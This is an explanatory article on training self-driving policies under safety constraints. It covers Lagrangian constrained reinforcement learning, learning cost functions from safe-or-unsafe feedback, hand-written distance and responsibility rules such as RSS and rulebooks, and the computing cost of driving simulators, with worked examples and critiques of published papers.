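# Learning driving safety from feedback on trajectories

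## How a driving policy is trained to be safe

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts and receives a score for the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. For a self-driving car, the score has to cover both progress and safety. Progress is easy to measure in metres, but danger is harder to measure because it depends on every nearby road user and what each of them does next. Some researchers have therefore stopped writing the safety score themselves. Instead, a person or a program judges stretches of driving as safe or unsafe, and the researchers fit a score to those judgements. This changes only one part of a standard method called constrained reinforcement learning.

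### A car behind a lorry

Suppose software is driving a car that is stuck behind a slow lorry on a highway. The car is the ego vehicle, and every other road user, including the lorry, is an actor. Once a second, the software receives a state (the positions, headings and speeds of all the vehicles) and returns an action (steering and acceleration). The policy is the function that turns states into actions, and it is usually a neural network. Forty seconds of driving produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A trajectory produced by running the current policy in a simulator is called a rollout.

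For each step, the reward function counts the metres gained, and the cost function gives 1 if the ego vehicle is too close to another vehicle or over the speed limit, and 0 otherwise. The total cost of a trajectory is therefore its number of unsafe steps. The table compares three ways of driving during the forty seconds, using made-up figures for easy arithmetic. Dense traffic means there are more slow vehicles beyond the lorry, so overtaking it gains little ground.

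| Behaviour | Progress, open road | Progress, dense traffic | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 800 m | 800 m | 0 |
| Wait for a gap, then overtake | 900 m | 820 m | 1 on average |
| Tailgate, pull out, cut back in | 1,000 m | 850 m | 6 |

Even the patient overtake averages one unsafe step, because now and then some other driver closes the gap.

### Why one weighted sum is awkward

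The simplest way to train on both numbers is to merge them into one score, progress minus a weight *w* times the number of unsafe steps. On the open road with *w* = 10, cutting in scores 940, the patient overtake 890 and staying put 800, so training produces a car that cuts in. With *w* = 150 the scores are 100, 750 and 800, so training produces a car that never overtakes. The patient overtake scores highest only for weights between 20 and 100 on the open road and between 6 and 20 in dense traffic, so no single weight makes it the best choice on both roads.

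*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of expressing driving rules, such as keeping away from other cars, when choosing a simulated car's controller from a precomputed set. The rules were either a penalty inside the reward or a separate constraint. The task was then changed to pulling over at the roadside, and in another test three vehicles blocked the road. Each scenario needed its own penalty weight, while the same constraint worked without changes. When the road was blocked, the controller chosen with the penalty tried to drive through the cars to maintain its speed, while the one chosen with the constraint stopped.

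*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, points out that a designer also has no way to work out the right penalty weight before training. Nothing converts a desired level of safety into a number that the designer could check in advance. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the policy from learning anything.

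Published driving rewards suggest that researchers mostly err on the small side. One way to see it is to ask how much driving pays for a crash. If a reward gives one point per kilometre and deducts 50 for a collision, then a policy that crashes every 50 kilometres scores zero, the same as a parked car, and anything slightly better counts as worth putting on the road. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out this break-even distance for nine published reward functions. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy with 2,000 times as many crashes as that driver. Seven of the nine scored a trip that ends in a crash halfway above a car that never leaves its parking space. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards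 hardly apply.)

Collision penalties are lenient because a heavy one, applied while the policy still drives badly, can teach it to stand still, and training then gets stuck there. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think designers can avoid it, for example by starting with a better policy or by raising the penalty towards its true value during training. In practice, people tune by hand. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the policy looked acceptable.

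The reward in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on an earlier formula that adds the car's speed at every step, subtracts 200 for a collision and 10 for going faster than 8 metres per second, and has smaller terms for leaving the lane and for sharp steering. A constant of −0.1 is meant to keep the car from standing still. At 8 metres per second, 25 steps of driving offset one collision. It is hard to see why the number should be 25 rather than 250 or 25,000.

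### A limit in place of a price

The alternative is to stop trading safety against progress and set a cap on the unsafe steps. The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The task is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J^r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c(\pi) \le c_{max}$$

where

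$$J^r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J^c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here *r* is the reward and *c* the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*. 𝔼 is the average over the trajectories the policy produces, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps (the lorry example uses γ = 1). The cost threshold $c_{max}$ is the largest expected total cost at which a policy still counts as safe. With $c_{max}$ = 1, the patient overtake is the best of the three behaviours in the table, both on the open road and in dense traffic.

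Ray and colleagues proposed constraints as the standard way to formalize safe reinforcement learning, partly because safety requirements tend to have a saturation point. Once a car keeps enough distance, adding more does not make it meaningfully safer. A threshold captures this, unlike a weight.

This definition of "safe" is weaker than the ordinary meaning. A threshold above zero allows some unsafe steps, and in their own benchmark the three authors allowed 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy that drives nine clean trips and spends ten steps of the next one tailgating meets a threshold of 1. Stricter versions exist, including limits on the worst few per cent of outcomes and limits that hold in every state. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, describes one that replaces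 the single penalty weight with a weight for each state.

### The Lagrangian method

Most training algorithms need one number to maximise, so the limit has to get back into the score somehow. The usual route is the Lagrangian method, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes as the most common one in constrained reinforcement learning. It turns the problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J^r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J^c(\pi)-c_{max}\big).$$

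This is a weighted sum again, except that nobody picks the weight. If a policy's cost is over the threshold, the bracket is positive, and a growing multiplier λ can push the whole expression down without end. If the cost is under the threshold, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where only the reward remains. So the solution has to respect the limit. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Run the current policy and average the total cost of the rollouts.
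2. Change the policy so as to raise its reward minus λ times its cost.
3. Set λ to λ + η(average cost − $c_{max}$), or to zero if that comes out negative, where η is a step size.
4. Go back to the start with the new policy and the new λ.

This example uses the open road with $c_{max}$ = 1, η = 3 and λ starting at 0, and assumes that the policy adapts fully between updates, although real policies shift a little at a time. With no penalty, the policy cuts in at a cost of 6, and λ becomes 0 + 3 × (6 − 1) = 15. Cutting in still scores best at λ = 15, so the cost is 6 again and λ becomes 30. The patient overtake now scores best, and its cost of 1 equals the threshold, so λ stays at 30. If a lucky batch of rollouts averages 0.5 unsafe steps, λ falls to 30 + 3 × (0.5 − 1) = 28.5. In dense traffic with the same settings, λ stops at 15 after one update, which is inside the narrower range that works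 there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint, and here that price differs between the two roads even though the threshold is the same.

If the step size η is too large, λ can oscillate. With η = 30 in dense traffic, λ jumps from 0 to 150, the car stops overtaking, and λ then drops by 30 per update until it reaches 0. The policy then goes back to cutting in and λ returns to 150, so it never lands between 6 and 20. This example is contrived, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such oscillation as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. As a remedy, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) borrowed the PID controller from engineering, so that the update also responds to the current size of the violation and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance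 the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead uses a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common training algorithm that makes an action more likely when its result is better than expected. The difference between the result and the expectation is called the action's advantage. PPO clips each update so that the policy changes only slightly. PPO-Lagrangian uses the same update, but replaces the advantage with the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, and adjusts λ as described above.

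Ray and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian on the 18 constrained tasks of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), in which simulated robots move around hazards. On average, its overshoot of the limit was less than 3 per cent of plain PPO's, and it earned 24 per cent of plain PPO's reward. With PPO-Lagrangian, a four-legged robot earned essentially nothing. Some loss of reward is intended, since plain PPO earned part of its score by running through hazards, but a robot that hardly moves has the same problem as the car that never overtakes.

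Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CRLLK*, trained small model cars to keep their lane, with one multiplier for drifting off centre and another for collisions. (The multiplier update in their paper should have a plus sign instead of a minus; as printed, λ would fall whenever the cost was too high.) In simulation, their two versions averaged 0.17 and 0.05 collisions per episode, against 0.38 and 0.34 for PPO with a fixed reward, and they also drove further. The learned weights clearly beat the fixed ones, but neither policy met the threshold of 0.02 that defined safety in training. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), which applies a multiplier to highway overtaking, therefore seems premature in concluding that the method "ensures" strict adherence to the constraints. The multiplier pushes a policy towards the limit, but whether the policy reached it has to be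 measured afterwards.

### When nobody has written the cost

All of this assumes a cost function. Critics have objected that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the cost, because a policy is free to engage in any dangerous behaviour the designer leaves out of the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also be used to learn costs.

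Two studies from 2017 are examples of such reward learning. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned a driving reward by asking people which behaviour they preferred. They had noticed that people find it difficult to demonstrate, for example, an aggressive driving manoeuvre or to give it a numerical reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on human choices between pairs of short clips. Both groups learned a reward from the preferences. Lindner and colleagues later took the simulator from the driving study and learned a constraint from preferences instead, with a known reward for things such as travel speed.

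Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, state the problem in the form that matters here. The reward is known and the threshold is known, but the cost is not, and it has to come from an evaluator, a person or a program that judges selected trajectories. In symbols,

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_c} J^r(\pi), \qquad \Pi_c=\{\pi : J^c(\pi)\le c_{max}\}.$$

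Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) fits a cost function to safe-or-unsafe labels, then uses that cost to train the policy with PPO-Lagrangian. The cost must be 0 or 1 for every state and action, because people find that easier to judge. Equation 1 in the paper has argmin, which is clearly a mistake for argmax, because argmin would select the safe policy that makes the least progress.

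It is slightly strange to know the threshold without knowing the cost. A threshold of zero makes sense however one defines "unsafe", but whether 40 unsafe steps, the threshold in some of the robot tasks, is strict or lax depends on how broadly the evaluator applies the word. Lindner and colleagues had treated both the cost and the threshold as unknown.

Chirra and colleagues give two reasons for learning the cost function. First, a complete one is hard to design because it has to cover every kind of unsafe behaviour, such as aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, and people disagree about what is safe. Second, it has to take account of every actor in the scene, so computing it in a detailed simulator can require too much computation. Both reasons seem plausible for real traffic, but the paper includes no measurements of either problem. In its driving experiments, the evaluator is a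 script that takes its labels from a hand-written cost function, so it was feasible to write and compute one in that setting.

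## Writing a cost function for lane changes and overtakes

Chirra and colleagues label driving with a script whose cost function assigns a cost of 1 when the ego vehicle leaves the road, drives backwards, breaks the speed limit or gets too close to another vehicle. The first three conditions depend only on the ego vehicle's own position, heading and speed, so each takes about a line of code. "Too close" is much harder to code, and it has to capture most of the danger in a lane change or an overtake.

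### Distance

The experiments run in Driver, the simple simulator from the 2017 preference study, which treats each vehicle as a point. For each nearby vehicle, let $d_x$ be the sideways distance and $d_y$ the distance along the road, in the simulator's own units. The vehicle is too close if

$$e^{-b(c_1 d_x^2 + c_2 d_y^2) + ba} \ge 0.4$$

with *a* = 0.01, *b* = 30, $c_1$ = 10 and $c_2$ = 2. Taking logarithms turns this into $10d_x^2 + 2d_y^2 \le 0.0405$, which is an ellipse around the ego vehicle. It reaches about 0.14 units ahead and 0.06 to each side.

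An ellipse longer than it is wide makes sense, since cars in neighbouring lanes often pass each other with little room. But this one reaches as far behind the ego vehicle as ahead, so the cost rises even when another driver tailgates it. The cost also has no term for speed. A 30-metre gap has the same cost whether it is closing at 2 metres per second, which leaves the ego vehicle 15 seconds to react, or at 30 metres per second, which leaves it one second.

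### Closing speed

The usual fix is to use time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A cost of 1 whenever time to collision is below, say, 3 seconds distinguishes the two cases above.

A cost based on time to collision fails when the cars' speeds match. If one car follows another at 30 m/s with a 5-metre gap, and both hold their speed, the gap isn't shrinking, so time to collision is infinite and the cost is 0. But if the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car brakes equally hard one second later, they collide about 1.3 seconds after the front car starts braking.

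Headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, catches this case. Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Autopilot*, trained car-following policies to imitate drivers recorded on German highways, with a headway limit as the safety constraint. They counted drivers who aim for a headway of 1 second or less as aggressive, around 1.5 seconds as normal, and 1.8 seconds or more as conservative. At 25 metres per second, those are gaps of 25, 37.5 and 45 metres. (As printed, their cost is 1 when the headway is above the limit, which would punish a car for keeping its distance. The inequality presumably points the wrong way.)

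*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* puts distance and closing speed into one formula for a three-lane highway:

$$\varphi = (\sigma + d_{min})^n - d^n - k\dot d$$

Here *d* is the distance to the other vehicle, $\dot d$ is its rate of change (negative when the gap is shrinking), $d_{min}$ is the minimum distance, and σ, *n* and *k* are tunable parameters. A positive φ means the situation is unsafe. The cost depends on how φ changes from one step to the next. If another driver cuts in and makes φ positive, the ego vehicle is penalized for that step, but not afterwards as long as it reduces φ by a set amount at each step. The single penalty is still a little unfair, since the other driver caused the situation, but penalizing the ego vehicle at every step until φ returned to zero would be worse.

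On a highway, though, the ego vehicle often gains on slower cars in the next lane, and the formula would treat each of them as an impending crash. The designers therefore set the lengthwise closing speed to zero for vehicles in other lanes. This removes the false alarms, but it also removes a warning that lane changes depend on. If a car in the left lane is 40 metres behind and gaining at 15 metres per second, the formula includes its distance but ignores its closing speed until the ego vehicle is in that lane.

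### An overtake decided by a distant car

Now suppose the ego vehicle is doing 25 metres per second on a road with one lane in each direction, behind a car doing 20. To get from a comfortable distance behind that car to a comfortable distance in front of it, the ego vehicle has to gain 50 metres. It gains 5 metres every second, so this takes 10 seconds. In that time it covers 250 metres, and an oncoming car at 25 metres per second covers another 250, so the overtake needs about 500 metres of clear road. In general,

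$$D = (v_{ego} + v_{oncoming}) \times \frac{\text{distance to gain}}{v_{ego} - v_{slow}}.$$

The answer is sensitive to the speeds:

| Situation | Time in the wrong lane | Clear road needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 s | 500 m |
| Oncoming car does 35 m/s | 10 s | 600 m |
| Slower car speeds up to 22 m/s | 17 s | 833 m |
| Ego vehicle does 30 m/s | 5 s | 275 m |

If the oncoming car is 400 metres away when the ego vehicle pulls out, every gap in the scene is still large, and time to collision is 8 seconds. With a limit of 3 seconds, the cost stays at 0 until the oncoming car is 150 metres away. By then 5 seconds have passed and the ego vehicle is level with the slower car. It needs another 5 seconds to finish overtaking but has only 3. The cost function therefore assigns a cost of 0 to pulling out, which was the mistake.

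Reinforcement learning can cope with some of this delay, because the total cost of a trajectory includes the later steps. If pulling out at 400 metres regularly leads to a cost a few seconds later, the policy can learn to wait. A reckless overtake that happens to end well is harder to learn from. If the ego vehicle pulls out before a blind bend and nobody is coming, every step costs 0. If one such overtake in fifty meets another car, training needs many of them to estimate the average cost accurately, whereas a passenger would object the first time.

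A designer could add a cost when the ego vehicle pulls out with less than *D* metres of clear road. This is an improvement, but the ego vehicle has to measure the speed of a car half a kilometre away and assume that the driver it is overtaking won't accelerate. The rule can also conflict with the other conditions. With a speed limit of 25 metres per second and one step per second, the overtake at 30 metres per second has a cost of 5 for speeding and the slower overtake has a cost of 0, although the slower one spends twice as long in the wrong lane.

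Chirra and colleagues added an overtake with oncoming traffic to Driver, but the cost function they describe has no term for clear road. A cost function learned from their script's labels will have the same omission.

### More road users

Measuring the distance to every vehicle takes little computation, even with fifty of them, but predicting what they will do takes a lot. If each of five nearby vehicles could plausibly do any of three things, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations to consider, and some of the vehicles' choices depend on what the ego vehicle does first.

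Simulators often leave this out. In Driver, the other vehicles follow fixed paths with some random noise. In the highway tests of *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, the other vehicles never change lanes and react to the ego vehicle only once it has entered their lane. A policy trained in such a simulator cannot learn that moving over gradually gives the driver behind time to make room.

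Driver also gives the policy the state of every vehicle in the scene, so nothing is hidden. On a real road, a van may hide a cyclist and then swing out to pass them just as the ego vehicle draws level. A cost function that uses the simulator's full state could penalize the ego vehicle for a danger it couldn't see. A cost function that uses only what the ego vehicle observed would need a separate rule for how fast to drive past places it can't see into.

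Right of way matters too, because the same gap can be acceptable for a driver who has priority but not for one who should have waited. The ego vehicle can also create a danger that another driver has to avert. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s and moves left, 30 metres in front of a car travelling at 35 m/s. The driver behind takes a second to react, which leaves 20 metres, and then has to brake at 5 m/s² to stay 10 metres clear. A rule with a minimum distance of 10 metres gives this lane change a cost of 0, even though it forced the other driver to brake hard. Penalising the ego vehicle for all hard braking behind it would be too strict, since some of those drivers were following too closely.

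*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) took an older shortcut and limited the manoeuvre itself, allowing at most two lane changes in ten seconds. It also used a keep-right rule and a safety check that assumed other cars would hold a constant speed. On a simulated highway, it was the only method tested that satisfied all the constraints at every step. Replacing the lane-change limit with a required speed gain of 0.25 metres per second over ten seconds led to much the same driving. The limit was intended for comfort and would be a poor safety rule, because it allows two lane changes that each force another driver to brake. The safety check had to catch those, and it assumed that staying in the lane is always safe.

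### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) is a much more careful attempt, made for Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It starts from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, since a car boxed in on all sides can't avoid a neighbouring car that drives into it. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

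For two cars in the same lane, the safe distance is

$$d_{safe} = \Big[v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\Big]_+$$

where $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ that of the car in front. The formula covers a bad case. The front car brakes at $b_{max}$, the hardest braking the model allows for, while the car behind keeps accelerating at *a* for its response time ρ and only then brakes, at $b_{min}$ or harder. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

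If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, *a* = 2, $b_{min}$ = 4 and $b_{max}$ = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 78 metres. Mobileye describes the rule as a mathematical version of the two-second rule from driving school, but the two-second rule would give 50 metres. If the car behind can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 32.5 metres.

RSS defines a safe sideways distance in a similar way. The distance must be large enough to leave a small margin between two cars even if both drift towards each other during the response time before correcting. A situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, so cars can still drive side by side or in a line. Responsibility depends on how the danger arose. If a car moves sideways into a lane where the lengthwise distance is already too short, it has cut in recklessly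 and has to back off. If a driver closes up on a car in the same lane, that driver has to brake.

Under RSS, the ego vehicle was at fault in the lane change above with either braking setting, because it left only 30 metres. A car doing 35 metres per second must stay 168 metres behind one doing 25 with the gentler braking, and 82.5 metres behind with the harder braking. RSS also avoids the 243 combinations, because it checks the ego vehicle against one other car at a time and assumes a bad case for each.

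A formula like this is attractive mainly because people can prove things about it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the lengthwise rules do not collide. This would be hard to show by testing alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take around 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a rate of one fatality per billion hours, and the count would restart after every change to the planning software. The same objection applies to any learned cost function. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies the rules to 37 situations that, according to the US road safety agency, precede about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles. The coverage is broad, but this is an analysis on paper by the company that proposed the model.

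The proof holds only when its assumptions are true. On ice, a car that can brake at only 3 m/s² needs more than 78 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the choice of numbers to discussions with regulators. With the cautious settings, all three driving styles in *Adaptive Autopilot* follow too closely at 25 metres per second, including the conservative one at its 45-metre target. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

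RSS also permits overtakes that most people would call bad. For cars driving towards each other, the safe distance is the distance both need to respond and stop. With the cautious settings, this is 234 metres when each car is travelling at 25 metres per second. So the ego vehicle may pull out with 400 metres of clear road, even if the overtake needs 500, and has to start braking when the oncoming car is 234 metres away. The cars won't collide if both drivers respond in time.

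### Rulebooks

RSS gives little guidance when the ego vehicle has to break one rule to keep another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for these cases, which its authors used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of all the other road users. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which can leave some pairs unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, *y* violates some higher-priority rule more than *x* does.

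For example, an obstacle may block the lane when there is no time to stop and the only way round it crosses a double line. Avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind the line, so the car crosses. If a car is oncoming in the other lane, both choices end in a collision. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault above avoiding those caused by others, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They say this "fully captures" the concept of RSS, which seems too strong. The ranking captures the idea of responsibility, but somebody still has to define fault, and most of RSS consists of that definition.

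When there is time to choose, the car can squeeze past the obstacle within its lane or cross the line to leave more room. A rulebook that doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping accepts either. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the line if clearance does.

A ranking avoids the trouble with weighted sums, since no amount of progress can outweigh a collision. However, it allows no trade-offs. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, a car that is one centimetre short of the required clearance will cross the line to get it. Rulebooks rank outcomes, but a driver has to decide before knowing the outcome. Even with "no collisions" at the top, the planner still needs predictions to determine whether 400 metres is enough for an overtake.

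Censi and colleagues suggest learning some parameters from data, such as how much clearance to leave around an obstacle, while keeping the safety rules fixed and giving them priority. They say the car could then adapt to local habits "without ever compromising safety", even if someone had tampered with the data. That is true only if the fixed rules cover everything that matters for safety. If the data came from drivers who pass cyclists at 40 centimetres, a car could learn to do the same without violating a rule against collisions.

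### When leaving the lane is right

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) present *TraCeS*, a method for learning from approvals and rejections of whole trajectories. They use lane departures to argue that the right cost depends on context. Leaving the lane at low speed to avoid a pothole or an animal may be acceptable, but leaving it at high speed on a clear road, or in bad weather, may not be.

Suppose a rule allows a car to spend at most two seconds outside its lane. A car that creeps around a pothole for four seconds breaks the rule, but a car that drifts over the line for 1.5 seconds at 30 metres per second doesn't. No time limit can allow the first and forbid the second, because the acceptable departure lasts longer.

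A designer can add exceptions, and some work well. Mobileye says that a car following RSS should veer into the next lane when an object suddenly appears, provided this causes no other collision. A rulebook can express the same priority. But a pothole may be shallow enough to drive over, and a deer at the roadside may or may not run. Low and colleagues warn that an over-engineered specification could have unintended consequences. Their argument is convincing, though it rests on examples, since their 12 benchmark tasks involve simulated robots and no road traffic. Every exception needs its own limits for speed, visibility and obstacle size, and people disagree about those limits.

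Much of driving can be covered by rules that are easy to write down, such as staying on the road, driving in the right direction and avoiding contact. Following distances and the clearest cases of cutting in are also easy to write down once somebody has chosen the parameters. Feedback is more useful for judging such things as whether an overtake was reasonable given what the driver could see, how much braking it is fair to impose on others, and when an obstacle justifies leaving the lane. Mobileye similarly distinguishes explicit rules, such as speed limits and stop signs, which it calls easy for a machine, from implicit ones that rely on common sense.

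A cost function can combine hand-written rules with a learned cost by giving a step a cost of 1 if either marks it as unsafe. A labelling mistake then can't override a hand-written speed limit. RLSF instead learns the whole cost from labels, including the conditions for speeding and leaving the road. That is reasonable for testing the method with a script that supplies the labels, but human evaluators would spend part of their time labelling speeding, which the car could measure itself.

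## Judging driving by software and what it costs

One reason Chirra and colleagues give for learning a cost function is that computing it in a detailed simulator takes a lot of resources. Those resources are of several kinds, and a learned cost function removes the need for only some of them.

### Where the computing time goes

Simulating vehicle motion takes the least computation with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as one front wheel and one rear wheel that never slip, so each step needs only a little trigonometry. A rigid-body simulation takes more computation because it also models suspension, tyre grip and contact between vehicles. If the policy drives from camera images, the simulator has to render an image for every camera at every step. If the other actors are supposed to react to the ego vehicle, each needs its own policy.

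Judging the driving can then add two more tasks. To judge whether a gap was safe, and not just whether it ended well, an evaluator needs several predicted futures for each actor. In recorded driving, people or software also have to mark every actor's position in each frame. A 20-second clip with 30 actors and ten frames a second needs 6,000 boxes. Simulated driving doesn't need this labeling, because the program placed the actors and already has their positions.

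The number of checks depends on how the evaluator treats the predicted futures. With *n* actors, *k* futures for each and *T* time steps, comparing every future with the ego vehicle's path takes *nkT* distance checks. If the actors' choices affect each other, the evaluator may have to consider all *kⁿ* combinations of futures, each of which takes *nT* checks. The table uses three futures per actor and 40 time steps, which is four seconds at ten steps a second.

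| Actors | Checks, each future on its own | Combinations | Checks, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 243 | 48,600 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 59,049 | 24 million |
| 20 | 2,400 | 3.5 billion | 2.8 trillion |

The count grows in proportion to the number of time steps only if each actor chooses once. If five actors make a new choice every second for four seconds, there are 243⁴ combinations, which is again about 3.5 billion.

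A single check takes very little computation. The simulator described in *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers each vehicle with three circles, so comparing two vehicles takes nine circle tests. Even 2,400 checks require only 21,600 small calculations, which a graphics processor does almost instantly. The main difficulty is the number of combinations.

### How fast simulators run

Waymax and GPUDrive store each vehicle as a box with a position and a speed, move it with a bicycle model or something similar, and run many scenes at once on a graphics processor. SceneFactory and MetaDrive both use rigid-body physics, but SceneFactory runs many scenes at once while MetaDrive runs one at a time. Zhu and colleagues timed most of these simulators on one machine and took GPUDrive's figures from its developers. They also timed an older version of their simulator, which used the same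 physics software as SceneFactory but processed vehicles one by one. In the table, a vehicle-step is one controlled vehicle advancing by one step.

| Simulator | Hardware | Vehicle-steps per second | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | RTX PRO 6000 | 64 million | 0.02 seconds |
| GPUDrive, during training | A100 | 200,000–500,000 | 2–5 seconds |
| SceneFactory, 256 scenes of 16 vehicles | RTX PRO 6000 | 19,250 | 52 seconds |
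| MetaDrive, 8 vehicles | Same machine, physics on the CPU | 1,390 | 12 minutes |
| Older version of SceneFactory | RTX PRO 6000 | 152–174 | 1.6–1.8 hours |

At an assumed processor price of $2 an hour, a million vehicle-steps cost about 3 cents in SceneFactory and less than $4 in the older version. A million steps is about nine hours of driving for one vehicle at SceneFactory's 30 steps a second.

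Kazemkhani, Pandva and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, advertise over a million simulation steps per second, and the simulator peaks at 2.3 million on an A100. But that count includes parked cars. In a typical recorded scene, only about 11 of up to 128 vehicle slots hold a car that a policy can usefully drive, which brings the rate down to around 200,000.

The Waymax speed of 64 million vehicle-steps a second looks too high. Zhu and colleagues ran 64 scenes with 16 vehicle slots each, so at that speed all 1,024 slots would advance one step in 16 microseconds. *Waymax* (2023) reports 2.86 milliseconds for one step of 16 scenes on an older V100 processor, which is about 180 times as long. A newer processor and fewer vehicles per scene may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even at the older speed, simulating a total of a million scene-steps, 16 scenes at a time, takes only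 three minutes.

The comparison does not include CARLA, a widely used simulator that runs on a game engine. CARLA has rigid-body physics and detailed sensor simulation but runs only one scene at a time, so the closest simulator in the comparison is MetaDrive. CARLA can also produce camera images, and rendering them is likely to take most of the computing time. The Waymo cars that recorded the dataset in Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *WOD-E2E*, have eight cameras, so simulating a million steps with the same cameras requires eight million images. Rendering these would take 22 hours at an assumed 100 images a second, or nine days at 10 images a second.

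Some newer simulators draw their images with learned models. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called RAD, which trains policies inside streets reconstructed by Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a program can draw from any viewpoint. A world model also generates what happens next, using a neural network. For both, the rendering time in seconds is again the number of steps times the number of cameras, divided by the images produced per second.

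Choosing the simulator that needs the least computing can lead to wrong conclusions about safety. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy with the bicycle model and another with rigid-body physics, then tested each in the other's simulator. The bicycle-trained policy reached its goal every time in its own simulator but only 47.3 per cent of the time with rigid-body physics, and its collision rate rose from 3.4 to 14.7 per cent. When the policy trained with rigid-body physics was tested with the bicycle model, 99.5 per cent of vehicles reached their goals, which Zhu and colleagues present as a successful transfer. But 48.2 per cent of them also collided with another vehicle on the way, which was possible because a collision didn't end the trip in these tests. That is a poor safety result, and software that measured only arrivals would miss it.

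### What a learned cost saves

With RLSF, the evaluator judges only some of the rollouts, and the learned cost function assigns costs to the whole batch. The simulator still has to produce every rollout, so moving the vehicles, drawing the images and running the reacting actors take the same computation as before. RLSF saves computation on work that only the evaluator needs, such as predicting alternative futures.

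A geometric cost function leaves little computing time to save. Zhu and colleagues timed each part of a simulation step with 64 scenes and 1,024 vehicles. The whole step took 135 milliseconds. Computing the rewards and checking which vehicles had finished or crashed took about 30 milliseconds, or 29 microseconds per vehicle. This included calculating the time to collision with other vehicles and with the road edge. In the older version, the same calculations took 11 per cent of the step and the physics took 52 per cent.

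The experiments in Chirra and colleagues' paper are an even weaker test of the claim about expense. They show that a policy can learn from a limited number of labels, which is useful when labels are expensive, but the script's short formula for Driver takes almost no computation.

A simple inequality shows when learning the cost saves time. Let *N* be the number of rollouts, *q* the number that the evaluator judges, *e* the time for one full evaluation, *c* the time to apply the learned cost to one rollout, and *K* the total time spent training the cost function. Learning is cheaper if

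$$Ne > qe + Nc + K, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad e > \frac{Nc+K}{N-q}.$$

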